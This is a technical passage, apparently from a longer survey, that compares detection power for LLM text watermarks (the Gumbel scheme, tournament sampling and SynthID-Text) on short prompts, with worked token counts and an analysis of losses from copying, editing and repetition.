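| A 90/10 choice for every token | 1.26 | 237 | 658 |
| One-in-four text | 1.13 | 870 | 2,470 |
| One-in-four text, scoring only the open tokens | 1.50 | 250 | 720 |

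For the even-choice, 90/10 and one-in-four texts, the Gumbel scheme needs between an eighth and two fifths less text at the 1% rate than a green list with a boost of 2. The difference is greatest when the model has many good options, because an unlikely token's Gumbel score rises as its probability falls, while every green token counts the same.

These counts include only scored tokens. With a four-token window, the first four tokens of a pasted text can't be scored, so a user would have to paste at least 66 tokens of the even-choice text to supply 62.

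If each of the six scored tokens in a ten-token command is a choice between two equally likely options, the Gumbel test catches about 8% of marked commands at a 1% false-positive rate. The six choices allow 64 wordings, so no distortion-free watermark could catch more than 64% at that rate, and the whole-text design of Huang and colleagues would catch 47%. Most of the gap between 8% and 64% comes from scoring each token separately and adding up the scores. When the text is a single token with equally likely options, the Gumbel test catches the same share as the whole-text design.

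Token counts for chat models are of the same order as those for even-choice text. Huang and colleagues needed an average of 93 tokens to detect the watermark in Llama2-7B-chat's output at a temperature of 1. Fernandez and colleagues detected it in 71% of Guanaco-7b's replies. If those replies were all equally open, that corresponds to about 80 tokens for 90% power at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with about 115 for the green list with a boost of 2.

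### A better score for open choices

The score −ln(1 − U), which Lattimore calls the exponential score, is one of many scores that increase with U. A tester can change the score without changing how the provider generates text. Li and colleagues looked for the best one.

They assume that the model never gives any token a probability above 1 − Δ, where the tester chooses Δ. They also assume that the U values behave like independent random numbers. They then judge a score by how fast the share of missed texts shrinks as the text gets longer, in the worst case that the assumption allows. For Δ up to one half, the best score is

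ln(U^(Δ/(1−Δ)) + U^((1−Δ)/Δ))

The worst case has only two options, with probabilities 1 − Δ and Δ. With Δ = 0.1 this is the 90/10 choice, and with Δ = 0.5 it is the even choice, for which the formula reduces to ln(2U). The factor of 2 doesn't affect the test, so the best score for the even-choice text is ln U, which other researchers had already proposed.

The next table shows how many tokens each score needs for 90% power at a 1% false-positive rate. The last column uses the value of Δ that fits the text.

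| Marked text | Exponential score | Log score | Score of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-choice text | 62 | 30 | 30 |
| A 90/10 choice for every token | 237 | 356 | 216 |

Changing the score cuts the length needed for the even-choice text by about half, from 181 tokens to 87 at a false-positive rate of one in a million. For a ten-token command with six even choices, power rises from 8% to 15%. No other test that uses only the U values of the chosen tokens can do better on even-choice text, because ln(2U) is the exact log-likelihood ratio between marked and unmarked tokens.

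The gain is much smaller for 90/10 choices, where the exponential score is already close to the best and the log score is much worse. Li and colleagues found that the exponential score beats the log score when the top token's probability is above about 82%, and does worse below that. In their sample of choices from ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, the top token was above this level 57% of the time. That favours the exponential score for ordinary chat output, but a prompt with many open choices could favour the log score.

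Real text violates an assumption behind the guarantee. In the same sample, the leading token had a probability of at least 99.9% in nearly a fifth of cases, so even a Δ of 0.001 would be too large for those tokens. The theorem also describes the limit of long texts, so it does not guarantee a particular power at 30 tokens.

The new score nevertheless did well in experiments at a 5% false-positive rate. In simulations with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, Li and colleagues drew the probability of the most likely token at random between 50% and 99.9%. The new score missed the fewest marked texts, followed by the exponential score and then the log score. The order was the same for text from OPT-1.3B. Li and colleagues set the thresholds in these tests with the normal approximation, so the results do not show how the score performs at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

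### Rare words and the inverse-square rule

In the running examples, the exponential score exceeds 1 on average by 0.5 for an even choice, which has 0.693 nats of entropy, and by 0.255 for a 90/10 choice, which has 0.325 nats. This excess is roughly proportional to entropy, so by the square-root rule the required length is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the entropy.

Lattimore explains why small changes to the score will not remove this inverse-square rule. In predictable text, most of the evidence comes from the occasional unlikely token, whose U must be extremely close to 1. Under the exponential score, a token with 1% probability scores only about five times the unmarked average, so a few such tokens are easily masked by random variation in the scores of hundreds of forced ones. He argues that the same problem affects every additive score that rarely takes extreme values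 in unmarked text, including SynthID-Text's.

His alternative rewards extreme values more strongly:

score = min(1/√ε, 1/√(1 − U)) − (2 − √ε), where ε = ln(1/α)/T

Here α is again the false-positive rate. The second bracket makes the score average zero in unmarked text. Without the cap 1/√ε, the term 1/√(1 − U) would average 2 in unmarked text and about 18 in marked text for a chosen token with a probability of 1%. The cap keeps a single unmarked token whose U happens to be close to 1 from causing a false positive. The cap is lower for short texts. At a 1% false-positive rate, it is 4.7 for 100 tokens and 2.3 for 25 tokens, so in the shorter text every U above 0.82 gets the same score. A short prompt therefore gains less from the new score.

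#### The two theorems

Lattimore proves an upper and a lower bound on the number of tokens needed. Both use a measure of openness, G, which is the sum of √(p(1 − p)) over the candidate tokens, where p is each token's probability. Tokens with a probability below ε contribute p(1 − p)/√ε instead. G is 0 for a forced token, 0.6 for a 90/10 choice between two tokens and 1 for an even one.

The upper bound holds for the Gumbel scheme with the new score, for any sequence of token probabilities, provided the U values behave like independent random numbers. The test misses at most a fraction 2α of marked texts once the sum of G over the text exceeds a constant times √(T × ln T × ln(1/α)).

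The lower bound applies to every distortion-free watermark that works token by token with independent random numbers. It assumes that the probabilities at each position are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that this distribution treats all tokens alike. Treating tokens alike represents a detector that has no information about the model. The lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors, so no other scheme of this type could need much less text asymptotically.

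Because the constants in the proof are loose, the upper bound guarantees detection of the even-choice text at a 1% rate only after about a billion tokens, although the exponential score needs 62. The lower bound rules out only lengths below about a tenth of a token. The proof of the upper bound also requires ε to be at most a quarter, which excludes texts under 19 tokens at a 1% rate and under 56 tokens at a rate of one in a million.

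#### Where the new test helps

The theorems are more useful for showing which kinds of text benefit from the new test. The 1/q growth mentioned earlier holds when every token has a small chance q of differing from the likely choice, because G is then about 2√q per token. If most tokens are forced and only a share s are even choices, as in the one-in-four text, the average G is s and the length still grows as 1/s². The new test avoids inverse-square growth in the first case but not in the second, where its guarantee is slightly worse than the exponential score's.

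Commands and templates often resemble the second case, with long fixed stretches and a few free choices. Lattimore suggests reducing 1/s² to 1/s by weighting each token according to a rough estimate of how open the choice was, much as EWD does for the green list.

He published no experiments, but in brief trials he found that the new score beat the exponential score on artificial texts designed to suit it and did slightly worse on real language. A tester could run both tests and give each half of the allowed false-positive rate. At an overall rate of 1%, this raises each threshold from 2.33 to 2.58 standard deviations under the normal approximation. For a short prompt, the higher thresholds could easily outweigh the benefit of running both tests.

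### An early variant with a fixed key sequence

In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) combined the Gumbel rule with U values taken from a fixed secret list, one entry per token, instead of from a hash of the preceding tokens. The generator starts each text at a random point in the list. The detector tries every starting point and keeps the best match.

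This design helps with short prompts because it can score even the first few tokens, which lack full preceding context. However, trying 256 starting points gives unmarked text 256 chances to match by accident. Longer lists therefore need more text, but going from 64 entries to 4,096 required only 4 to 8 more tokens for the same strength of evidence.

With a list of 256 entries, Kuditipudi and colleagues reported reliable detection from 35 tokens in news continuations by the base models OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, even after randomly changing 40% to 50% of the tokens. But they measured the median p-value over 500 texts, and a median of 0.01 means the test caught only about half of the texts at a 1% false-positive rate. A filter that has to catch 90% would need longer texts.

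Detection was much weaker for Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions. Only around 25% of its answers to 200 typical requests had a p-value of 0.01 or less, although their median length was about 100 tokens, nearly three times the length of the 35-token news texts.

Kuditipudi and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call watermark potential, the average of 1 − p over the tokens the model wrote. It was 0.67 for OPT-1.3B, 0.59 for LLaMA-7B and 0.28 for Alpaca-7B, compared with 0.5 for the even-choice text and 0.125 for the one-in-four text. Watermark potential equals the signal per token under the log score, so by the square-root rule, Alpaca's answers would need roughly four to six times as much text as the news continuations. The green list with a boost of 2 did noticeably better on Alpaca, largely because it made the model's wording less predictable.

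These models date from 2022 and 2023, so their numbers are weak evidence about current chatbots, but the gap between them is consistent with instruction-tuned models varying their wording less.

### Less variety with the same key

The Gumbel scheme doesn't distort the model's probabilities for each token when averaged over keys, but a provider normally uses one key for a long time. With that key, the hash gives the same U values whenever the same few tokens precede a choice. If the model's probabilities are also the same, the generator always picks the same token.

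The effect is easy to see in lists. Kuditipudi and colleagues used a version of the scheme that hashes only the preceding token and asked Alpaca-7B for 20 titles for a paper on watermarking. The same separator, such as a comma or a line break, came before every item, so the items tended to start the same way and the list degenerated into repetition. A four-token window improved the lists considerably, but the text was still noticeably repetitive sometimes.

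The basic scheme can also repeat whole replies. If two users send exactly the same request under the same key and settings, they get the same answer word for word, and asking again does not produce a new version. Detection of a model-written prompt can therefore succeed or fail for many people at once, and false flags can also affect many people at once. The power figures above are averages over many keys and texts, and a popular prompt counts as only one sample no matter how many people use it.

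The fixed list avoids some of this repetition because each reply starts at a random point. With 256 entries, the same request can produce up to 256 different replies, but after about 20 requests, two replies have probably started at the same point and so have the same wording.

A provider that hashes the preceding tokens can restore variety by drawing some tokens with ordinary randomness. Those tokens carry no watermark signal, but they are indistinguishable to the detector, so it scores them too. Drawing a quarter of the tokens in the even-choice text this way raises the length needed at a 1% false-positive rate with the exponential score from 62 tokens to about 105.

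## Counting tokens for tournament sampling and SynthID-Text

Tournament sampling, which Gemini's watermark uses and Anthropic has adapted for Claude, also leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average over keys. Unlike the Gumbel scheme, it applies the key in many small steps, called layers. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 layers, so each scored token gives the detector 30 values, each zero or one. The number of tokens a test needs depends heavily on how the detector combines these values.

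### A small tournament

The key and the preceding tokens determine a value of 0 or 1 for every candidate token in each layer. Without the key, these values look like independent coin flips. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 75% and "grey" 25%, and a three-layer tournament assigns these values:

| Layer | "overcast" | "grey" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

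The tournament might then go as follows:

1. The generator draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed. It gets "overcast" six times and "grey" twice.
2. It pairs them at random. In two of the four pairs, "grey" meets "overcast" and wins, because it has the higher value in layer 1. The other two pairs contain only "overcast", so two copies of each word remain.
3. In layer 2, both pairs contain one copy of each word. The values are equal, so ordinary randomness decides, and each word wins once.
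4. In the final, "overcast" beats "grey" by 1 to 0, and the generator writes "overcast".

The detector recomputes the values for "overcast", which are 0, 1 and 1. They add up to 2, while an unmarked token would average 1.5.

A 30-layer tournament played this way would need 2³⁰ candidates, more than a billion for every token. The generator can get the same result by updating the probabilities layer by layer. Let G be the total probability of all tokens with the value 1 in the current layer. The winner of a match has the value 0 only if both candidates do, which happens with probability (1 − G)². The tokens with the value 0 share this probability in proportion to their own, and the tokens with the value 1 share the rest. A token with probability p and value g therefore gets the new probability

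p × (1 + g − G)

In the example, layer 1 raises "grey" from 25% to 44%, layer 2 changes nothing, and layer 3 raises "overcast" from 56% to 81%. The generator then draws one token from the final probabilities. Google's developer documentation describes SynthID-Text this way, as an adjustment to the model's logits after top-k and top-p sampling have removed unlikely tokens.

### Why each match has two candidates

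The method is distortion-free because g and G both average one half over keys, so they cancel in the update formula and the token keeps its probability p on average. Each later layer uses fresh values, so the same argument applies.

The cancellation fails with three candidates per match. If a model gives "status" a probability of 90% and one alternative 10%, a single layer with two candidates raises "status" to 99% when only "status" has the value 1 and lowers it to 81% when only the alternative does. The layer leaves the probabilities unchanged when the values are equal, so the average stays at 90%. With three candidates, the 99% becomes 99.9% and the 81% becomes 72.9%, so the average falls to 88.2%.

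In return, three candidates give a stronger watermark than two. When two tokens are equally likely, the winner has the value 1 in the first layer 69% of the time with three candidates and 62.5% with two. Dathathri and colleagues tested both versions, and Google put the two-candidate version into Gemini. They first compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses and found no significant difference in how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

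### How much signal each layer adds

If both candidates in a match are the same token, the key has nothing to choose between, and the winner's value is 1 half of the time. If they are different tokens, the winner's value is 1 unless both have 0, so the chance is three quarters. The probability that two draws give the same token is C = Σp², the sum of the squared probabilities. The winner's expected value is therefore

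C × 1/2 + (1 − C) × 3/4 = 1/2 + (1/4)(1 − C)

This is 0.5 for a forced token, 0.545 for a 90/10 choice and 0.625 for an even choice. It cannot exceed 0.75, however many options the model has.

The second layer starts from the probabilities that the first one left. For an even choice, the two tokens have equal values in the first layer half of the time, and the probabilities stay at 50/50. Otherwise they become 75/25, which raises C from 0.5 to 0.625. The average of 1 − C is then 0.4375, and the expected value in the second layer is about 0.609. The decline continues:

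| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value for an even choice | 0.625 | 0.609 | 0.597 | 0.578 | 0.547 | 0.518 | 0.507 |

*More Haste, Less Speed* proves that the expected signal never increases from one layer to the next, and that the same holds for other distortion-free watermarks built from layers. For a given key, each layer makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. Averaged over keys, these shifts cancel, but the sum of the squared probabilities increases.

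Each layer therefore removes some of the randomness in the choice. If a model without a watermark chooses twice between two equally likely tokens, the results differ half of the time. With a watermark and the same key and preceding tokens, they differ about 17% of the time after 10 layers and 3% after 30. A provider can use fewer layers to keep more variety between replies, which the basic Gumbel scheme does not allow.

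### Token counts with a plain and a weighted mean

The simplest detector averages all the zeros and ones. In unmarked text they are fair coin flips, so the total for one token has a standard deviation of √30/2, or 2.74. An even choice raises the expected total by 1.19 over the 30 layers. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google’s SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, give the threshold for the average as

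1/2 + zₐ / (2√(mT))

where m is the number of layers and zₐ is again 2.33 for a 1% false-positive rate. A 100-token text has to average more than 0.521. The even-choice text averages 0.540 and usually passes, while the one-in-four text averages 0.510 and usually fails.

The plain mean uses the evidence inefficiently because it counts all layers equally. For an even choice, the last ten layers supply about a tenth of the signal but a third of the random variation. A weighted mean gives the early layers more influence. The table shows how many scored tokens are needed for 90% power when each layer is weighted by its expected excess over 0.5 in the even-choice text.

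| Marked text | Plain mean, 1% | Weighted mean, 1% | Plain mean, one in a million | Weighted mean, one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-choice text | 64 | 37 | 184 | 108 |
| A 90/10 choice for every token | 338 | 225 | 950 | 635 |
| One-in-four text | 1,100 | 660 | 3,070 | 1,850 |

The weights do not have to fit the text closely. Weights calculated for 90/10 choices would reduce the 225 tokens in the second row by only about two.

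For the even-choice text, the plain mean needs about as many tokens as the Gumbel scheme's exponential score (62 at a 1% false-positive rate), and the weighted mean comes close to the best Gumbel score (30). So the choice of score matters more here than the choice of scheme. For a ten-token command with six scored tokens, all even choices, the plain mean detects 8% of marked copies at the same false-positive rate, and the weighted mean detects 12%.

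A threshold that suits long texts is far too low for short ones, because the average score varies more when there are fewer tokens. If a tester set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on 400-token texts and applied it to prompts with 25 scored tokens, the test would flag 28% of unmarked prompts. For the weighted mean, Google DeepMind therefore advises developers to calculate a separate threshold for each text length or to use a test that converts the score into a p-value.

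### More layers or weaker layers

Omidi and colleagues prove that as layers are added, the power of the plain test first rises and then falls towards the false-positive rate, because the later layers add noise but almost no signal. In the even-choice text, the plain mean works best with about 12 layers, where it needs 47 tokens, compared with 64 at 30 layers.

Their theorem places the peak at the layer where no token has any randomness left. The even-choice text peaks much earlier, when later layers still carry some signal but too little to offset their noise. The proof doesn't account for this because it assumes that the average signal per layer is constant.

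Omidi and colleagues also measured the effect on 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each, generated at a temperature of 1. For Gemma-7B, power at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 4% with one layer to 88% with 28, then fell to 1% with 100. Noise alone cannot explain the fall, because the test should still have caught about 30% of the texts even if the extra 72 layers had carried no signal. Something else in the experiment probably contributed.

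*More Haste, Less Speed* found a much smaller effect within the usual range. At 250 tokens and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the plain score detected 85.5% of Mistral-7B texts with 25 tournament layers and 83.2% with 30. For Llama-3.2-3B, the difference was only 0.2 percentage points.

The same paper proposes weakening every layer to leave more randomness for later ones. Its generator mixes the probabilities from before and after each layer, usually with 80% of the weight on the updated ones, which keeps the watermark distortion-free. For 150-token texts from Llama-3.2-3B, power at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 rose from 75.1% to 79.7%. Across five random seeds, the average gain was smaller, at two percentage points, but the researchers still report it as statistically significant.

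In the even-choice text, the weaker layers reduce the length needed with a plain mean from 64 tokens to about 50. They don't help with a weighted mean, where the test needs 38 tokens instead of 37. Weakening the layers and weighting them both correct the excessive influence of late layers. A tester can weight the layers without the provider's help, but only the provider can weaken them.

### The Bayesian detector

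Dathathri and colleagues used a third detector for most of their experiments. It learns from marked and unmarked example texts how much evidence a 0 or a 1 provides in each layer, and returns the probability that a text is marked.

When the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, for example, a marked token has the value 1 in the first layer with a probability of 62.5%, against 50% for an unmarked one. A 1 therefore multiplies the odds that the text is marked by 1.25, and a 0 by 0.75. In a layer with no randomness left, both factors are 1, so the value has no effect. The detector also uses a token's values in earlier layers to estimate whether the candidates in the next match were different tokens. Omidi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this detector never loses power when the provider adds layers, though the gains eventually stop.

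| Detector | What it needs besides the key | How the tester can control false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | Nothing | Exact calculation, as for coin flips |
| Weighted mean | A weight for each layer | Calculation or simulation for each length |
| Bayesian | Marked and unmarked texts for training | A threshold measured on unmarked texts, or simulation |

The probability the detector returns depends on the share of marked texts in its training data. If half of those texts were marked, then in a stream where 5% of prompts are marked, a returned probability of 90% corresponds to a 32% chance that the prompt is marked.

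*TextSeal* does not use the Bayesian detector in its comparisons, on the grounds that the detector has no controlled false-positive rate and does not transfer well between kinds of text. The detector also doesn't work with *TextSeal*'s method for finding watermarked passages in longer documents, which needs p-values for many overlapping windows.

The first objection is serious if a tester treats the detector's output as a probability and flags everything above, say, 99%. It is less serious if the tester uses the output only as a score. The trained detector is a fixed formula applied to zeros and ones, which are coin flips in unmarked text, so the tester could simulate millions of random sets of the right length and see how often the score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold chosen this way, a detector trained on the wrong kind of text would miss more marked prompts but would not flag more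 unmarked ones.

### Detection rates in the *Nature* experiments

Dathathri and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 1, using questions that call for several sentences of explanation. They set the threshold at the top 1% of scores from about 10,000 human answers. That is enough answers to set a 1% false-positive rate, but far too few for a rate of one in a million.

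According to values Omidi and colleagues give from the paper's graphs, SynthID-Text detected 85% of Gemma 7B's watermarked answers at 400 tokens and a temperature of 0.7, and the Gumbel scheme detected 73%. At 50 tokens, they put SynthID-Text's highest detection rate in any setting at around 30%.

If scores follow normal distributions of equal width, 85% power at 400 tokens implies that 90% power would take about 460 tokens, or about 600 with the Gumbel scheme. These lengths are closer to those for the 90/10 text than to those for the even-choice text. Like the estimates for the green-list scheme, they may be too low.

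Tournament sampling had a larger advantage over the Gumbel scheme at low temperatures, and the two performed similarly when the model's token choices were less predictable. For a text in which each token is a choice between two options with probabilities of 75% and 25% at temperature 1, the plain mean needs about 100 tokens to reach 90% power at a 1% false positive rate. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to about 340 tokens.

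Two features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to prompts. The researchers produced texts of a given length by cutting off longer answers. A 50-token sample was therefore the opening of a long explanation, which probably leaves more freedom of wording than a complete 50-token instruction. They also describe a detector that gives no verdict on uncertain texts and reaches 95% power at a 1% false-positive rate on the rest. Such a detector would have to give no verdict on most short prompts.

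A deployed model may also carry a weaker watermark than the one in the experiments. Providers often speed up generation by having a small model propose several tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. Dathathri and colleagues offer two ways to combine this technique with the watermark, one that preserves the signal but may slow generation, and another that keeps the speed but may make the watermark harder to detect.

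### Results from other models

The *Nature* results come from small models that were current in 2024. *More Haste, Less Speed* independently tests SynthID-Text on three other instruction-tuned models, with 30 layers at full strength and equal weights. The first two rows cover a collection of web text, and the last covers 96 stories.

| Model | 150 tokens, 1 in 1,000 | 150 tokens, 1 in 100,000 | 250 tokens, 1 in 1,000 | 250 tokens, 1 in 100,000 |
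|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75% | 62% | 94% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | 73% | 46% | 92% | 75% |
| Llama-3-70B | 51% | 20% | 76% | 44% |

These detection rates are much higher than those for Gemma 7B in *Nature*, even at stricter false-positive rates. The difference probably comes more from the kind of text and the settings than from the detector, since these results use the plain mean, which is the weaker method.

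The watermark was hardest to detect in text from the largest model, which is consistent with larger models' next-token choices tending to be less random. However, the story test was small and used different requests, so size may not be the only reason.

The paper also reports median p-values, which show that the watermark signal is uneven across texts. Half of the 150-token texts from Llama-3.2-3B had a p-value below about 1 in 7 million. If all the texts had been equally unpredictable, about 98% would have been detected at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, but only 75% were. A token count based on the typical text is therefore too low for a large group of more predictable texts.

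By the square-root rule, the median text would reach a p-value of one in a million at about 125 tokens for Llama-3.2-3B, 200 for Mistral-7B and 340 for Llama-3-70B. At a 1% false-positive rate, the lengths fall to about 30, 50 and 80 tokens, well below those the researchers tested. At each of these lengths, the test would catch only half of the marked texts.

*TextSeal* includes a more recent model, Qwen 3.5-27B, and reaches the opposite ranking from the *Nature* paper. On 400-token answers at a temperature of 0.8, its Gumbel-based watermark was easier to detect than SynthID-Text when replies varied equally. Meta researchers were presenting their own scheme in *TextSeal*, just as the developers of SynthID-Text were in the *Nature* paper.

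The two comparisons also used different detectors. Dathathri and colleagues tested SynthID-Text with 30 layers and the trained Bayesian score. *TextSeal* tested it with 2 to 20 layers and the mean score, and used a small language model to weight its own watermark's scores by entropy. A better score alone can cut the length needed by 40% or more in the even-choice text, so neither result settles which sampling rule is better.

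### "Three sentences" and "200 tokens"

Press reports have given two much shorter lengths, though neither is a guaranteed minimum. The Decoder reported Google DeepMind's claim that SynthID can work on as few as three sentences. Schneier (2024) wrote in *Watermark for LLM-Generated Text* that Google's watermark is detectable in as few as 200 tokens.

The 200-token figure matches the length Dathathri and colleagues chose for one comparison of the distorting version of SynthID-Text with the green-list scheme. They did not present it as the shortest detectable text. With Gemma 7B at a temperature of 0.7 and a 1% false-positive rate, the 85% power at 400 tokens converts to roughly 50% at 200 tokens for the version used in Gemini.

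Three sentences of 20 words each come to about 80 tokens. The same conversion gives a power of about 20% at that length, and the figures for Llama-3-70B's stories suggest about 50%. The claim is reasonable if it means that a test can sometimes detect the watermark in three sentences. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, the test would miss almost all watermarked passages of that length.

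Google DeepMind's announcement, *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024), gives no minimum length and says only that the watermark works best on longer and more varied responses, such as essays.

Sentences in prompts are also often much shorter than 20 words. For example, "Summarise this report. Use three bullet points. Keep the tone formal." has three sentences but only about 15 tokens, of which about 11 can be scored with a four-token window. If all of those were even choices, the weighted mean would detect only about 28% of watermarked copies at a 1% false-positive rate. If only every fourth token were open, it would detect about 3%.

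## Scoring pasted text and pooling several messages

The token counts for all three schemes assume that the text reaches the detector unchanged. Copying, editing and repetition each reduce the number of tokens that carry a signal. A tester who has several prompts from one source can recover some of the loss by adding the prompts' scores.

### Tokens lost in copying and editing

With a four-token context window, a 20-token snippet pasted after other text has 16 usable tokens, because the first four have the wrong context. A three-token window, as in *TextSeal*, would leave 17.

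Edits cause a similar loss. If the user replaces a word in the middle of the snippet, the new token did not come from the keyed draw, and the next four tokens have a different context. A single replacement spoils five of the 16 tokens. The detector cannot identify the edit, so it still scores the spoiled tokens, which add only noise.

If the user replaces each token with probability e, a token keeps its signal with probability (1 − e)⁵. With 10% of the tokens replaced, 59% keep their signal, and by the square-root rule the text must be almost three times as long. With a one-token window, 81% would keep it, and the text would need to be about 1.5 times as long.

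Copying can change the tokens a detector scores, even if the user edits nothing. Many tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) treat a word and the space before it as one token, so "Summarise" is tokenised differently at the start of a line than in the middle. A full stop at the end of a snippet may also merge with the line break that follows it.

Losing formatting can weaken the watermark signal more. A chatbot often marks bold text with asterisks, which are also tokens. They may disappear when the user copies the displayed text, and each gap spoils the scores of up to four tokens after it. A prompt with many headings and bullet points can lose much of its signal.

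### Repeated contexts

With a fixed key, repeated contexts can make a generator repeat itself and, in extreme cases, get stuck in a loop. *TextSeal* describes a trial in which a reasoning model wrote 5,000 solutions to math problems with each of several watermarks. After removing repetitive, unfinished and wrong solutions, the researchers kept 1,991 with the basic Gumbel scheme and 2,400 without a watermark. They attribute the difference to loops.

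Repeated-context masking prevents this. The generator keeps a list of the contexts used in a reply, applies the watermark the first time a context occurs, and uses ordinary randomness whenever that context recurs. This makes the scheme distortion-free for the whole reply as well as for each token.

*TextSeal* can delay the switch to ordinary randomness because it has two keys. The second occurrence of a context uses the other key, and only the third goes unmarked. However, the second key weakens the signal, so detection takes more tokens than with a single key. The default setting, which uses one key for 90% of the tokens, requires about 22% more, and an even split would require twice as many as a single key.

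In one variant of masking, the list starts with the contexts in the user's request, so text that the model copies from the request stays unmarked. This is useful when someone asks a model to improve a prompt they wrote and the reply keeps most of their sentences. The variant removes little signal, because a model has almost no choice of words when it copies a sentence. But the detector does not have the request, so it still scores the copied tokens.

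Fernandez and colleagues solved the repetition problem in the detector by scoring each combination of context and token only once. In *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether this discards useful evidence. They simulated texts in which 15% to 20% of the data was repeated. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, tests that counted every repeat flagged about 3% of unmarked texts. Counting each combination once brought the rate back to about 1%, and the tests missed about as many marked texts as before. On 2,000 human-written news texts, tests that counted each combination once had false-positive rates mostly between 0.6% and 1.4%.

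For the Gumbel scheme, Cai and colleagues also prove that the best score uses the value of a repeated combination only once, though the number of repeats can still affect its weight. When the model may be nearly certain of its tokens, a combination that occurs twice gets up to twice the weight of one that occurs many times. A token that the model picks every time a context returns was probably easy to predict, so it reveals little about the key. The proof leaves a gap at intermediate levels of certainty, where no rule meets their definition of optimal.

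When a context repeats but a different token follows, the Gumbel scheme gives that token its own pseudorandom value, so it counts as new evidence. But if the generator uses masking, it leaves the token after a repeated context unmarked, so the detector should skip every repeated context, even if the next token is new.

### A 30-token snippet from start to finish

Suppose a model with a Gumbel watermark, a four-token window and masking writes the following prompt, which has 30 tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one.

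"Summarise the report for a customer. Use three short bullet points for the main findings and three for the open questions. Keep it friendly."

A user pastes it after the words "Please do this:" and changes "customer" to "colleague". The tester then loses tokens in four ways:

1. "Summarise the report for" has the wrong context, which leaves 26 tokens.
2. The phrase "three short bullet points for the" occurs twice. The second time, "for", "the" and "open" each follow four tokens that have already appeared in the same order. The generator left these three tokens unmarked and the detector skips them, so 23 remain.
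3. The edit spoils "colleague" and the next four tokens (the full stop, "Use", "three" and "short"). The detector still scores all 23 tokens, but only 18 carry a signal.
4. "Summarise" now has a space before it and becomes a different token. It was part of the context for "a", so 17 tokens carry a signal.

The table shows the power at a 1% false-positive rate if every marked token were an even choice between two options. It uses the log score, the best score for such text.

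| After this step | Tokens scored | Tokens with a signal | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | 26 | 26 | 85% |
| Repeated contexts | 23 | 23 | 78% |
| One edited word | 23 | 18 | 44% |
| Changed first token | 23 | 17 | 38% |

The edited word reduces power the most because the five tokens it spoils stay in the test. Skipping the three repeated contexts reduces power much less. After all four steps, power is below 1% at a false-positive rate of one in a million. If only about one in four of the 17 tokens was an open choice, power is about 3% even at a false-positive rate of 1%.

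### A marked snippet in a longer message

People often paste a snippet of model-written text into a message they wrote themselves. If the tester scores the whole message, the unmarked tokens dilute the signal. For w marked tokens in a message of n tokens, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to w/√n, so making the message four times as long without adding marked tokens halves the ratio.

The tester could instead search for the snippet by scoring many stretches of the message, called windows, and keeping the best result. But each additional window makes it more likely that unmarked text will score highly by chance, so the tester must apply the Bonferroni correction, as with multiple keys.

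Suppose a message with 400 scored tokens includes 26 marked even-choice tokens, the most that an unedited 30-token snippet can supply. With the log score and an overall false-positive rate of 1%, the options compare as follows.

| What the tester scores | Number of tests | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Only the snippet, because its position is known | 1 | 85% |
| Every window of exactly 26 tokens | 375 | 14% |
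| Every window of any length | about 80,000 | 0.7% |
| The whole message | 1 | 5% |

The correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring windows share most of their tokens. A simulated threshold would give the searches somewhat more power, but still far less than a test at a known position. A chat interface can often locate pasted text directly by recording which part of the message came from the clipboard.

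#### Searching fewer windows

*TextSeal* tests fewer windows by placing them on a grid. The window length doubles at each stage, and windows of the same length start half a length apart. The idea comes from *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. With a shortest window of 16 tokens, a 400-token message has only 91 windows, and the power is about 13% if a 32-token window happens to cover the whole snippet. But the shortest window in *TextSeal* is 64 tokens by default, which is too long for most pasted instructions.

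The *TextSeal* detector runs three tests: one on the whole text, one on the best single window and one on a combination of up to five separate windows. After correcting for the search over windows, it keeps the strongest result and multiplies the p-value by three to account for choosing among the tests. A fully watermarked text therefore loses very little detection power.

The researchers placed 400 marked tokens in unmarked Wikipedia text. The whole-text test failed to reach a p-value of 0.01 once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. The combined detector still reached a p-value below 0.0001 at 12,000 tokens, where 3.3% of the text was marked. In an 8,000-token document, it detected the watermark when the 400 tokens were split into two or three pieces. It failed with five pieces of about 80 tokens each, and many prompts are shorter than that.

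Searching is less useful in short messages. The same paper gives an approximate formula for when a search beats a whole-text test. For the even-choice text, it implies that searching every possible window is never better in messages of fewer than about 380 tokens. At 400 tokens, the search is better only if 40% to 60% of the message is marked. A smaller snippet is too weak to overcome the correction, and the whole-text test already works well when more of the message is marked.

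Once a text passes the test, *TextSeal* drops the correction and highlights the tokens where the average score is high. This locates the boundaries between marked and unmarked passages more precisely, but the false-positive rate applies only to the text as a whole, so a highlighted sentence may be the user's own.

#### Weights and calibration

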